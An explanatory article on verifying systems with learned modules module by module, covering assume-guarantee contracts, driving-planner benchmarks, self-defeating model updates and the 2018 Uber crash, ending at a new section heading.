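# Verifying systems module by module when some modules are learned

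## What is verified, and why module by module

In modular verification, which computer scientists more often call compositional verification, engineers check each part of a large system separately and infer from the results that the whole system meets its requirement. They check each part against its own specification, a precise statement of which behaviours are correct for all the inputs the part may receive. Researchers first developed the method for ordinary software and hardware. Since about the mid-2010s, they have tried to extend it to systems with learned modules, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from fitting to data. The other parts of these systems are rule-based, consisting of code, logic or control laws that people wrote explicitly.

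### The three inputs

Verifying a system means determining whether a model of the system, S, satisfies a required property, Φ, when it operates in a model of its environment, E. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) poses the problem for AI systems in this form. A proof establishes that Φ holds in every run that S and E allow. A test runs the system, or a simulation of it, on chosen inputs and gives evidence about those runs only. A counterexample is a single run in which Φ fails, which is enough to show that S does not satisfy Φ in E.

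A yes from the verifier therefore holds only for the environment model E. If E leaves out rain, the proof does not cover rain. Making E as permissive as possible does not solve this. If E lets obstacles appear one metre in front of a moving car, no brake could stop the car in time, and the verifier reports failures that no engineer could act on. A yes also holds only for the specification Φ, and whether Φ captures what people want from the system is a separate problem.

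### An emergency brake as a closed loop

A standard example is the automatic emergency brake that Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) simulated in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*. The car has a forward camera and a radar with a range of 30 metres. Within that range, the radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead. Beyond it, the brake depends on a neural network that classifies each camera image as containing a car or not. If the network detects a car at long range, the brake enters a warning mode.

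The braking controller takes in the car's speed, the obstacle's speed, the distance between them and the network's output. From these it computes a time to collision and related safety indices, and their values select one of four modes:

- safe, in which the car does not need to brake;
- warning, in which the driver should brake;
- braking, in which the system slows the car because the driver has not;
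- collision mitigation, in which a crash has become unavoidable and full braking reduces the damage.

The last element is the vehicle dynamics, a model of how the car's speed and position respond to the brakes and the transmission.

Only the network is learned. The controller is rule-based, meaning that somebody wrote down its modes and thresholds. The dynamics are physics rather than software, but engineers describe them with explicit equations, so for analysis they belong with the controller.

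Together these parts form a closed loop, in which the system's outputs change what it senses next. Braking changes the car's position, the new position changes the next picture, and the next picture may change the braking. An error in the network can grow or vanish as it travels round this loop.

For this brake, Φ is the property that the distance to the obstacle stays above zero at all times. The environment model has a stationary car ahead, a starting speed between 0 and 40 miles per hour, a starting distance between 0 and 60 metres, and any colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels. There are 256 to the power 1,800,000 such pictures, too many to test them all.

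Dreossi and colleagues searched for counterexamples and found several. In one, the simulated car used AlexNet, a widely used image classifier, and started at 25 miles per hour, 40 metres from another car in the middle of the road in a dim picture. The network missed the obstacle and the simulated car hit it. The same happened from 27 miles per hour and 45 metres. When the researchers kept that speed and distance but moved the obstacle to the side of the picture, the network recognised it and the brake worked.

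Other misses did no harm. In a run that started at 28 miles per hour, 50 metres from the obstacle, the network failed to see the obstacle but the car still avoided it. A second network, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, which made no difference because the brake uses the radar at that range. Whether the brake is safe depends on where in the loop the network's mistakes fall, so counting them does not settle the question. The search could not prove the brake safe either, because it looks for failures, and finding none proves nothing about the runs it did not try.

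### Contracts and the basic rule

To reason about the brake in pieces, engineers need a way to state what each piece requires of the others. Programmers have long had one, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, provides a small example. Suppose a method takes two integers, x and y, and returns *more* = x + y and *less* = x − y. Its author claims that *less* is smaller than x and *more* is larger. This claim is a postcondition, which must be true whenever the method returns. Dafny rejects the program because y might be zero or negative. Adding the precondition 0 < y, which must be true whenever other code calls the method, lets Dafny prove the postcondition. Callers must then establish that y is positive, and in return they can rely on the postcondition.

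When Dafny checks a method, it ignores the code inside all other methods and uses only their pre- and postconditions. If an absolute-value method's only postcondition is that the result is at least zero, Dafny cannot prove that calling it on 3 returns 3, even though the code does return 3, because a method that always returned 0 would also satisfy that postcondition. A specification therefore has to be strong enough for the callers' proofs.

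A contract (A, G) generalises this to any kind of module by pairing an assumption A with a guarantee G. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) calls a module a valid implementation if G holds of it whenever A does, and an environment valid if it satisfies A. One contract refines another when it can replace it everywhere, which roughly means that it assumes no more and guarantees no less. For example, the absolute-value method's contract with the full postcondition refines the one with the weak postcondition.

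The rule for combining modules needs one more piece of notation. Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨Φ⟩ for the claim that any system which contains M and satisfies A also satisfies Φ. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, give the simplest rule for two modules:

$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\; M_1\; \langle \Phi\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}\rangle\; M_2\; \langle A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\; M_1 \parallel M_2\; \langle \Phi\rangle}$$

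If M1 is safe under assumption A, and M2 satisfies A without any assumption of its own, then M1 and M2 running together are safe. Showing that M2 satisfies A is called discharging the assumption.

The running example is a communication channel. Module M1 accepts an input, sends it on, and waits for an acknowledgement. Module M2 receives what M1 sent, produces an output, and acknowledges. The property Φ requires inputs and outputs to come in pairs, input first. M1 cannot ensure this alone, since nothing in M1 stops stray outputs. But M1 satisfies Φ if we assume that exactly one output occurs between each sending and the acknowledgement that follows, and none at any other time. Inspecting M2 by itself shows that this assumption is true, so nobody has to examine the two modules running together.

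Cobleigh and colleagues point out that the rule is one-directional and does not support circular arguments. This restriction matters in a closed loop. Suppose a camera module is accurate only while the car stays in its lane, and the car stays in its lane only while the camera module is accurate. Even if both statements are true, the rule cannot be used to conclude that the camera module stays accurate and the car stays in its lane.

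### What modularity buys

The oldest reason to verify module by module is to limit the number of states that must be checked. A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, has to store the states it has visited, and the number of combined states multiplies with each added module. Ten modules of ten states each can have ten billion joint states, but checking them separately involves only a hundred, plus whatever the assumptions add. A badly chosen assumption can be as complicated as the module it replaces, which can cancel the benefit. Still, Pasareanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) generated assumptions by algorithm in several case studies and found that the modular method could scale significantly better than checking the whole system at once.

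In industry, working module by module also allows results to be reused. Facebook's Infer, a tool that looks for bugs in source code without running it, works out an approximate precondition and postcondition for each procedure and applies them wherever other code calls it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes a bug that Infer found this way in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. One line used a value that could be null, and the null originated several procedure calls away.

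Infer also keeps its results between runs, so according to Facebook it needs to analyse only the parts of the software that have changed. It finishes within about 15 minutes on a typical code change, while a run over a whole program can take more than an hour. The difference affected whether engineers acted on the results. They fixed almost none of the issues when Infer ran overnight on the entire Android codebase and they received the results as lists, but over 70% when the same analysis commented on each change during code review. Infer misses some bugs and does not certify that code is free of them, so this is evidence about the efficiency of modular analysis, not the strength of its conclusions.

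Verifying module by module could save work when a system has a learned module, because developers retrain networks often. If they prove that the controller and dynamics are safe under an assumption A about the network, that proof still holds after each retraining, and they only need to check that the new network satisfies A.

### The premise that is hard to supply

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) applied the rule to an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a taxiway. M1 was the controller and the aircraft's dynamics, and M2 was the camera and its neural network. Standard model checking can handle the first premise. They judged it infeasible to check the second formally, because the network is too complex and because the camera and the changing conditions around it are hard to describe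 mathematically.

Before a network can be checked against an assumption, somebody has to write the assumption down, and that can also be difficult. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* states that compositional verification needs compositional specification, so it must be possible to specify each component formally. For a perception module this may be impossible, since defining its correctness would require a formal definition of every kind of road user. In the emergency brake, the controller and the dynamics fit the method well, but the network, which most needs assurance, does not.

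Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. They pointed to seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, and argued that the designs of AI systems should be verifiable too, especially under a "componentized architecture", where guarantees about single components combine, according to how the components connect, into properties of the whole system. The components they had in mind included predictive models, state estimates, policies and learning elements. They added that the field lacked the formal "algebra" to define, explore and rank the possible designs.

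Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which Richard Mallah wrote as input for a conference, repeated that a component-based architecture seemed promising. It also called the verification of whole AI systems underexplored.

The remark about a missing algebra holds for comparing entire agent designs, which Russell and colleagues wanted to do, but an algebra for the narrower job of combining guarantees already existed. *The Quotient in Preorder Theories* (2020) traces it to C. Negulescu, who devised it for concurrent programs, and to Benveniste and colleagues, who reintroduced it for engineered systems in general. Its composition operation takes the contracts of two modules and yields the contract of the pair. Its quotient operation takes the contracts of the whole system and of one module, and yields the contract that the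 rest of the system must satisfy. In an example from *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023), the quotient is used to compute what the rest of a vehicle must satisfy, given the specifications of the vehicle and of an existing powertrain. All these operations take contracts as input, so composition can't be applied to the camera network if nobody can write a contract for it, though the quotient suggests that one might calculate the missing contract from the others.

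Researchers now commonly propose contracts for learned modules. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends them at every boundary between a neural and a rule-based part. Each contract includes assumptions about conditions such as sensor quality and weather, and guarantees that may be probabilistic or given as a set of possible values. The paper states that such a contract records what engineers expect of the module and is not by itself a formal guarantee that the module will meet those expectations.

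## Dividing the work between learned and rule-based parts

A contract between a neural part and a rule-based part of a system requires a boundary between the two. Designers decide whether that boundary exists, and where it lies, when they choose which jobs to give to learned modules and which to write as rules.

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule more than twenty years old that makes a car follow the one ahead, shows the attraction of writing things out. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, give it as

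$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^{2}$$

where v is the car's speed and s the gap to the car ahead. An engineer sets the acceleration limit a, the target speed v₀, the safety margin s* and the exponent δ by hand. On a clear road a slow car accelerates at nearly a. The second term cancels that acceleration as v approaches v₀, and the third does so as the gap shrinks towards s*. If the car brakes unexpectedly, an engineer can put the recorded speed and gap into the formula and see which term was responsible. A verifier can reason about the same equation.

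But the formula covers only following a car in a lane, and every other situation needs more rules. In *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation*, Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano (2026) say that rules make behaviour observable and formally verifiable. They also say that large rule sets are brittle, because a minor change can force revisions across many interdependent rules and disrupt behaviour that used to work.

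Some judgements are hard to write down as rules. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, gives the example of a car on a two-way road with a puddle ahead (*A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, 2025). The sensible move is to drive round it through the empty oncoming lane. A programmer would have to set penalties for driving through water and for entering the oncoming lane that balance correctly on every road. A network can learn the trade-off from recordings of human driving, but then the trade-off isn't written anywhere in the code.

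### Where the boundary can lie

In the emergency brake described earlier, perception is learned and everything after it is rule-based. Full driving systems can use the same division. Learned detectors produce a list of objects with their classes, positions and speeds, and a rule-based planner computes a trajectory (a path with timings) that avoids them. The object list is an explicit interface that people can read.

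Designers can also let a learned planner propose trajectories and have rules check them. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) runs a mainly learned planner and a rule-based one side by side. A checker projects all other road users forward at their present speed and direction, and it rejects any trajectory that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. A scoring formula picks the better of the remaining proposals. If neither passes, the car brakes hard in a straight line, which is a simple case of the fallback controllers covered in a later section. In simulation, the stricter check and harder braking together reduced at-fault collisions to 16, from 25 with either planner alone. Passing this simple check does not prove a trajectory safe, because real drivers change speed and direction.

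*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reverses the order with a hybrid planner in which a rule-based planner normally drives. If each of its 15 proposals would crash, leave the road or make no progress, control passes to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. The learned part acts rarely, and only in situations that the rules could not handle, where a guarantee would matter most.

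An end-to-end design has no boundary between learned and rule-based parts. Tesla's network takes in camera pixels and other sensor data and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. The British company Wayve likewise trains a single model for the whole driving task, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

### The dispute over interfaces

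Explicit interfaces help with testing as much as with proof. Agarwal (2026), director of onboard autonomy at General Motors, compares modular and end-to-end designs in *Compound AI*. Engineers can inspect and validate each stage of a modular system separately, and such systems need little data, but they extend poorly to new places and rare situations. End-to-end systems have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In Agarwal's view, guardrails around an end-to-end network make it safer but leave its inner workings just as hard to inspect and validate.

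Modular verification has a more basic need for interfaces, because the rule from the previous section requires an assumption A about what one module passes to another. If engineers can interpret only the input pixels and the output steering commands, they cannot state A for any signal in between, and a runtime monitor has no interpretable signal there to check.

Elluswamy agrees that modular systems are easier to debug, and says Tesla used to build them for that reason. But he objects that the interface between perception and planning is ill-defined and loses critical information. Detections may be uncertain, and it is difficult to carry that uncertainty through every later stage. He adds that a single network has a predictable delay, whereas branching code can take a varying amount of time to run.

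The categories at an interface can also be wrong for the job. If the object list has no entry for standing water, even a well-written planner that works from the list cannot steer round a puddle. Zheng and colleagues favour explicit interfaces but accept that uncertainty and meaning may be lost or altered at each boundary. They recommend that a perception module pass on a label such as "pedestrian" together with the evidence for it, how uncertain it is, and where and for how long it is valid. The module should also report "unknown" when its assumptions fail. This richer interface would reduce the loss but lengthen the contract.

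The main developers now combine elements of modular and end-to-end designs. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, began with many specialised models and has moved to fewer, larger ones. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the old approach "modular spaghetti" but also rejects a pure end-to-end network as a black box. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems "are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale. The Israeli supplier Mobileye argues for a more modular design than Waymo's. Its *Compound AI* describes several models, each optimised for one sub-task.

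Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that combines the two approaches. The components exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns, and engineers can train all the components together. The system also produces a readable description of objects and roads, which a separate layer uses to validate each proposed trajectory. General Motors plans a similar system, in which the trajectory generator receives both embeddings and a readable description of objects.

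Such designs only partly restore the boundary that a contract needs. A contract about the object list would cover what the validation layer receives, but the trajectory generator also uses embeddings that no contract describes. Waymo says the validation layer checks trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws, but also calls it AI-based and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is not purely rule-based. Tesla's network can likewise output objects, road boundaries or explanations in words when engineers ask for them. Elluswamy says these outputs help engineers interpret the model and give some guarantees of safety. However, the network produces them alongside the steering command, and a correct output does not prove that the command relied on it.

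Each company is defending the design it sells, and neither Waymo's posts nor Elluswamy's talk includes measurements comparing the designs. Axios pointed out that Waymo wants the industry to adopt safety standards that favour a company with Waymo's head start.

### Planners compared

Academic benchmarks compare designs, but mostly for planning alone. The best known is nuPlan, a simulator built on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. A planner controls the car for 15 seconds per scenario and receives a score from 0 to 100 based on progress, comfort, safety margin and obeying the speed limit. Causing a collision usually reduces the score to zero. The surrounding traffic either replays its recorded movements or reacts to the car, depending on the mode.

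In 2023, Dauner and colleagues tested planners on the 1,118 scenarios in the Val14 set, and the old rule-based IDM formula beat every established learned planner they tried. They then built PDM-Closed, which runs IDM with five target speeds and three positions across the lane, simulates the 15 resulting trajectories and picks the best. It scored 92 to 93, against 72 to 73 for the best learned planner. A version with a learned add-on for long-range prediction won that year's nuPlan competition.

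Learned planners were better at predicting what the human driver had done, but that skill did not carry over to closed-loop simulation. In one scenario, a learned planner's small errors accumulated until the simulated car left the road.

Some of the rule-based advantage may have come from the benchmark. The reacting traffic runs on IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) acknowledges that this may favour planners that make the same assumptions. IDM traffic cannot be the whole explanation, because PDM-Closed led by as much when the traffic only replayed recordings. But PDM-Closed's scoring formula also closely resembles nuPlan's own, and every planner received a perfect list of objects and a detailed map.

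Since then, learned planners have nearly matched PDM-Closed on ordinary scenarios, and one has outscored it in traffic that reacts to the planner. Hybrids now score highest. The last column below gives results on interPlan, a benchmark of unusual and highly interactive situations.

| Planner | Type | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, reacting traffic | interPlan | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
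| PlanCNN | learned | 73 | 72 | – | Dauner and colleagues |
| IDM | rule-based | 75.6 | 77.3 | 31.2 | Le Large and colleagues |
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 | Le Large and colleagues |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 89.9 | 82.4 | 24.7 | Le Large and colleagues |
| FlowDrive | learned | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 | Le Large and colleagues |
| GIGAFLOW | learned | – | 93.8 | – | Le Large and colleagues |
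| FlowDrive* | hybrid | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44.1 | Le Large and colleagues |
| Mosaic | hybrid | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 | Le Large and colleagues |

*CarPLAN* (2026), another learned planner, scores 91.4 and 84.6 on the two Val14 tests, close to FlowDrive. FlowDrive* adds rule-based post-processing to FlowDrive and scores 3.6 points higher in replayed traffic and 7.6 higher in reacting traffic, which is roughly what the post-processing contributes. Mosaic combines FlowDrive* with PDM-Closed and beats the better of the two by 10 points on interPlan.

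Developers usually justify learning by its ability to handle unusual situations, so results in those situations matter more than the Val14 averages. So far, those results do not support the justification. In *Dash2Sim* (2026), which tests planners in simulated roadworks reconstructed from dashcam videos, PDM-Closed beat the purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points, and a hybrid came first. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes and drives very cautiously. *RAD-LAD* (2026) attributes part of PDM-Closed's poor results on rare situations to this fixed design, and reports that a newer rule-based planner that can replan its route does significantly better. However, *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the IDM traffic with learned, more varied drivers, and finds that this shows the advantages of learned planners more clearly.

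All of these tests supply perfect perception, which no real car has. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested planners without it. The experiment used UniAD, an end-to-end driving model whose intermediate outputs include readable objects and forecasts. It froze UniAD's perception and replaced only the learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners. The tests ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from real drives and inserts extra cars. Nine of the sixteen beat UniAD's own planner, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. The gains were largest with stationary and oncoming cars, and there was no gain against cars that steered at the test vehicle. The best textbook planner beat many learned systems, but the learned model WA-JEPA scored higher on the same scenarios, at 44.9.

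Look also traced some crashes to a specific module. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so UniAD's planner was at fault. The cause of the other 151 crashes is undecided, because a better planner might have avoided them too. This test requires a network that exposes an object list, as UniAD does.

### Good modules that combine badly

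Each of Look's sixteen planners combines one of four methods for finding a path with one of four methods for timing the drive along it. RRT*, which finds a path by growing a tree of random samples, scored 28.0 with one timing method and 41.0 with another, the second-lowest and second-highest scores of the sixteen. The pair that came first in HUGSIM was mediocre on nuPlan. So even with rule-based parts, ranking modules tested alone would not have identified the best combination.

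Learned modules add a further difficulty because developers keep retraining them. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues called this problem entanglement and summed it up as "changing anything changes everything". In *Fixes That Fail* (2021), Wu, Guo and colleagues examine one consequence, which they call a self-defeating improvement. Suppose a model v passes its output to a model w. Engineers replace v with v′, which has a lower error on v's own test, and retrain w on the new outputs. The improvement is self-defeating if w still ends up with a higher error than before.

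To find out how this can happen, they split the error of w into three parts. Write ℓ for the error on w's task, w* for the best possible solution, w† for the best solution that uses v's output, and w†_H for the best one of the type that engineers have chosen, such as a linear classifier. Then, on average over the data,

$$\ell(w\circ v)-\ell(w^*)=\big[\ell(w^\dagger\circ v)-\ell(w^*)\big]+\big[\ell(w^\dagger_H\circ v)-\ell(w^\dagger\circ v)\big]+\big[\ell(w\circ v)-\ell(w^\dagger_H\circ v)\big]$$

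The first bracket grows if v′ is more accurate in ways that do not matter to w and less accurate in ways that do. The second grows if w's model type is too simple to use the better output. The third grows if w would need more training examples than it has. With two upstream models, w can also get worse if it has learned to use a pattern in their mistakes, because it loses that information when one of them stops making mistakes.

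Wu and colleagues then produced the effect in a system like one a self-driving car might use. A network compares the pictures from two cameras and estimates disparity, the sideways shift of each point between them, from which the system calculates distance. Two other networks use the result to detect cars and pedestrians. A change in training reduced the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. After retraining, one car detector's average precision, a score out of 100, fell from 39.9 to 38.8, and the matching pedestrian detector's fell from 34.4 to 27.6. With a second type of detector, the losses were smaller, and one of its four scores did not fall.

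The likely causes differed for cars and pedestrians. The new disparity network was better within 20 metres but worse beyond that, where most cars are. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the input had improved, but the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier. When the researchers trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparity network helped, and the score rose from 30.5 to 34.2.

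In contract terms, the new network refines the old one only if it meets every requirement that the other modules relied on. It had a lower average error, but it did not meet the car detector's requirement for accuracy at long range. If engineers had written that requirement down as a guarantee, the new network would have failed the check before anyone installed it. Wu and colleagues say that learned models rarely behave like ordinary software modules because they lack such specifications.

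*MedForge-RSI* (2026) studies a system that detects faked medical images and keeps revising itself. In one run, the system accepted seven changes at once, each safe on its own. Together they reversed its balance between the two kinds of error, so that it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. Ten more rounds of revision did not fix this. The changes were to a single detector rather than to separate modules, but they also show that parts which pass separate checks can fail when combined.

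### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

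The system classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", then predicted its path from its recorded past positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, the goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded its past positions. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary.

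| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
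| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded the evidence that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The prediction rule depended on the assumption that the perception module would not change an object's class while tracking it, and the module violated that assumption. The fault would have been the same whether the classifier was learned or hand-written.

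The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Its rules defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Another rule then held back braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the human operator took over, but the system did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber had added the delay to compensate for unreliable detection, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision after the delay, the system would sound a warning and slow down gradually, without braking fully to soften the impact.

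The rule therefore depended on an attentive operator. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before the crash. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB found that Uber rarely checked on its operators and that its inadequate safety culture contributed to the distraction.

The one-second delay probably mattered less than the preceding four seconds, when the system kept discarding the woman's movements. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even if the car had begun to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, within the same limits, it would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 miles per hour.

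The car, a Volvo, also had a factory-fitted emergency brake, which was off. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on such a rule so that both systems could run together. It also removed the one-second delay and kept the tracking history when an object's class changed. Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through the new software. It reported that the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version contained other changes, so the replay does not show how much of the gain came from keeping the tracking history.

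## Why a learned module has no specification to check against

Engineers seldom have a written requirement of the kind that would have stopped Wu and colleagues' disparity network, for several reasons. Some apply equally to hand-written code and others only to certain learned modules, so they need separate treatment.

### The task resists definition

A specification for a pedestrian detector would have to determine, for any grid of pixels, whether it shows a pedestrian. Dictionary definitions are not nearly precise enough for this. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from Merriam-Webster's definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", and suggests that "person" would be closer to what engineers intend. A car should also brake for somebody in a wheelchair. But "person" is no easier to define in terms of pixels.

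*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposes conditions to narrow down the concept of a pedestrian. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is very probably a pedestrian. This is sufficient but not necessary, because it excludes wheelchair users, people with one arm and people whose heads are hidden behind something. Being less than 8 feet tall is necessary, but most things under 8 feet are not pedestrians. The two conditions don't settle whether an object is a pedestrian if it meets the second but not the first.

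Writing the first condition in formal logic does not help. It becomes, roughly,

$$\exists\, l,l',a,a',t,h \in I:\; \text{Leg}(l)\wedge\text{Leg}(l')\wedge\text{Arm}(a)\wedge\text{Arm}(a')\wedge\text{Torso}(t)\wedge\text{Head}(h)\wedge\text{Connected}(l,l',a,a',t,h)$$

for an image I. To check it on an actual image, a program needs definitions of "leg" and "arm" over pixels, and nobody has those either. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* calls this the grounding problem.

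*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* points out that the difficulty exists for any implementation of the detector, learned or not. If a programmer wrote the detector by hand in clear code, a reviewer could follow every line and still have no statement of the correct output to compare it with. An example of the reverse is a network that learns to sort lists, which *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* mentions. Nobody can read the sorting method off the network's weights, yet its specification is short and complete: the output contains the same items as the input, in order. Opacity makes it hard to check a module against a specification, but it does not explain why the specification is missing.

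The two problems occur together because, as *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) remarks, developers tend to use learning where they cannot write a specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* proposes a related rule for ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, under which engineers must program any safety requirement they can completely specify instead of using learning. The rule covers "Detect obstacles within 10 metres", because radar or lidar with suitable signal processing can do it. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, this stricter requirement can sometimes replace the requirement to detect pedestrians, which cannot be completely specified. It cannot do so when a car is bound to hit one of two obstacles and must distinguish the person from the other obstacle.

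### Labelled data leave most answers open

In place of a definition, developers collect examples and have people label them. The labels fix the right answer for a finite number of inputs. Take an invented training set of four objects, and two simple rules that a model might learn from it:

| Object | Width | Speed | Label | Rule A: pedestrian if under 1 m wide | Rule B: pedestrian if moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
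| walking adult | 0.5 m | 1.4 m/s | yes | yes | yes |
| running child | 0.4 m | 3 m/s | yes | yes | yes |
| parked car | 1.8 m | 0 | no | no | no |
| parked van | 2.0 m | 0 | no | no | no |
| *standing adult* | 0.5 m | 0 | none | yes | no |
| *moving car* | 1.8 m | 10 m/s | none | no | yes |

Both rules get all four labelled objects right, and they disagree on both unlabelled ones. Rule A is clearly better, but we can only tell that by using knowledge that is not in the data.

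D'Amour, Heller and colleagues measured the same effect in real networks in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed. On the usual test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies scored 75.9%, give or take 0.11 points. Yet two copies disagreed, on average, on 16% of those images. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings, they disagreed on 51%. Some of these disagreements may be between two wrong answers, because the copies averaged only 26% accuracy on ObjectNet.

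Accuracy also varied more across the copies when the images were altered. Its standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated images, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on altered ones. A larger model first trained on a much bigger collection did better, with disagreements of 6% and 25%. More data and larger models therefore reduce the freedom that the labels leave, but they did not remove it here. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that all but the simplest tasks and models have this problem to some extent.

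Labels can rest on undefined concepts. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed people who build perception systems for cars. One interviewee described annotators who had to mark whether another vehicle was in the car's own lane, but could not agree which lane that was during a lane change. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* argues that a dataset used in place of a specification should meet the same requirements as a specification, including correctness, completeness and consistency. A dataset with inconsistent labels does not meet these requirements, even before training.

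### The valid inputs are undefined

A contract must include an assumption about what the module will receive. The emergency brake's camera could produce 256 to the power 1,800,000 different pictures. Nearly all of them look like static, and there is no known rule over pixels for identifying the ones that a camera on a road could take.

A scene, by contrast, takes only a few variables to describe. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents an emergency braking system for avoiding pedestrians, which its developers built and tested in a simulator. To generate images, they varied the pedestrian's speed, walking angle, distance from the car and sideways position, which gave 616 patterns of movement. Combining these with eight pedestrian figures made 4,928 scenarios.

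Seshia and colleagues call the space of such descriptions the semantic feature space, and call the process that turns a description s into an image R(s) the renderer. Engineers can then state requirements about scenes where they could not state them about pixels. For example, a network f should give similar outputs for similar scenes:

$$\forall s,s':\quad s\approx s' \;\Rightarrow\; f(R(s))\approx f(R(s'))$$

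In a simulator, the renderer R is a program. On a real road, the world and the camera produce the picture, which also depends on things the description leaves out, such as dirt on the lens. A guarantee over scene descriptions covers real driving only as far as the description and the renderer match real conditions.

Engineers can also put conditions on the images directly. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) translates a system's operating conditions into limits on what its detector may receive. The average brightness must lie in a set range, and the main patterns in the image must have wavelengths above 20 pixels, which allows backgrounds from clear sky to grass. Software can check both limits on every image. But a plain grey rectangle could pass, so the limits rule out some bad inputs without defining the good ones. Another condition, that objects appear equally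 often in all parts of the picture, applies only to a collection of images, so it can't be checked on a single image.

Requirements engineers have long had a formula for what is missing here. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) takes it from Zave and Jackson:

$$D, S \models R$$

Here D stands for the assumptions about the environment, S for the specification of the machine, and R for what people want. D plays the same role as the environment model from the first section. Engineers who write S by hand can write D next to it. A learned module depends on assumptions about its training data and surroundings, but perhaps nobody has written them down.

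### Error rates do not work as contracts

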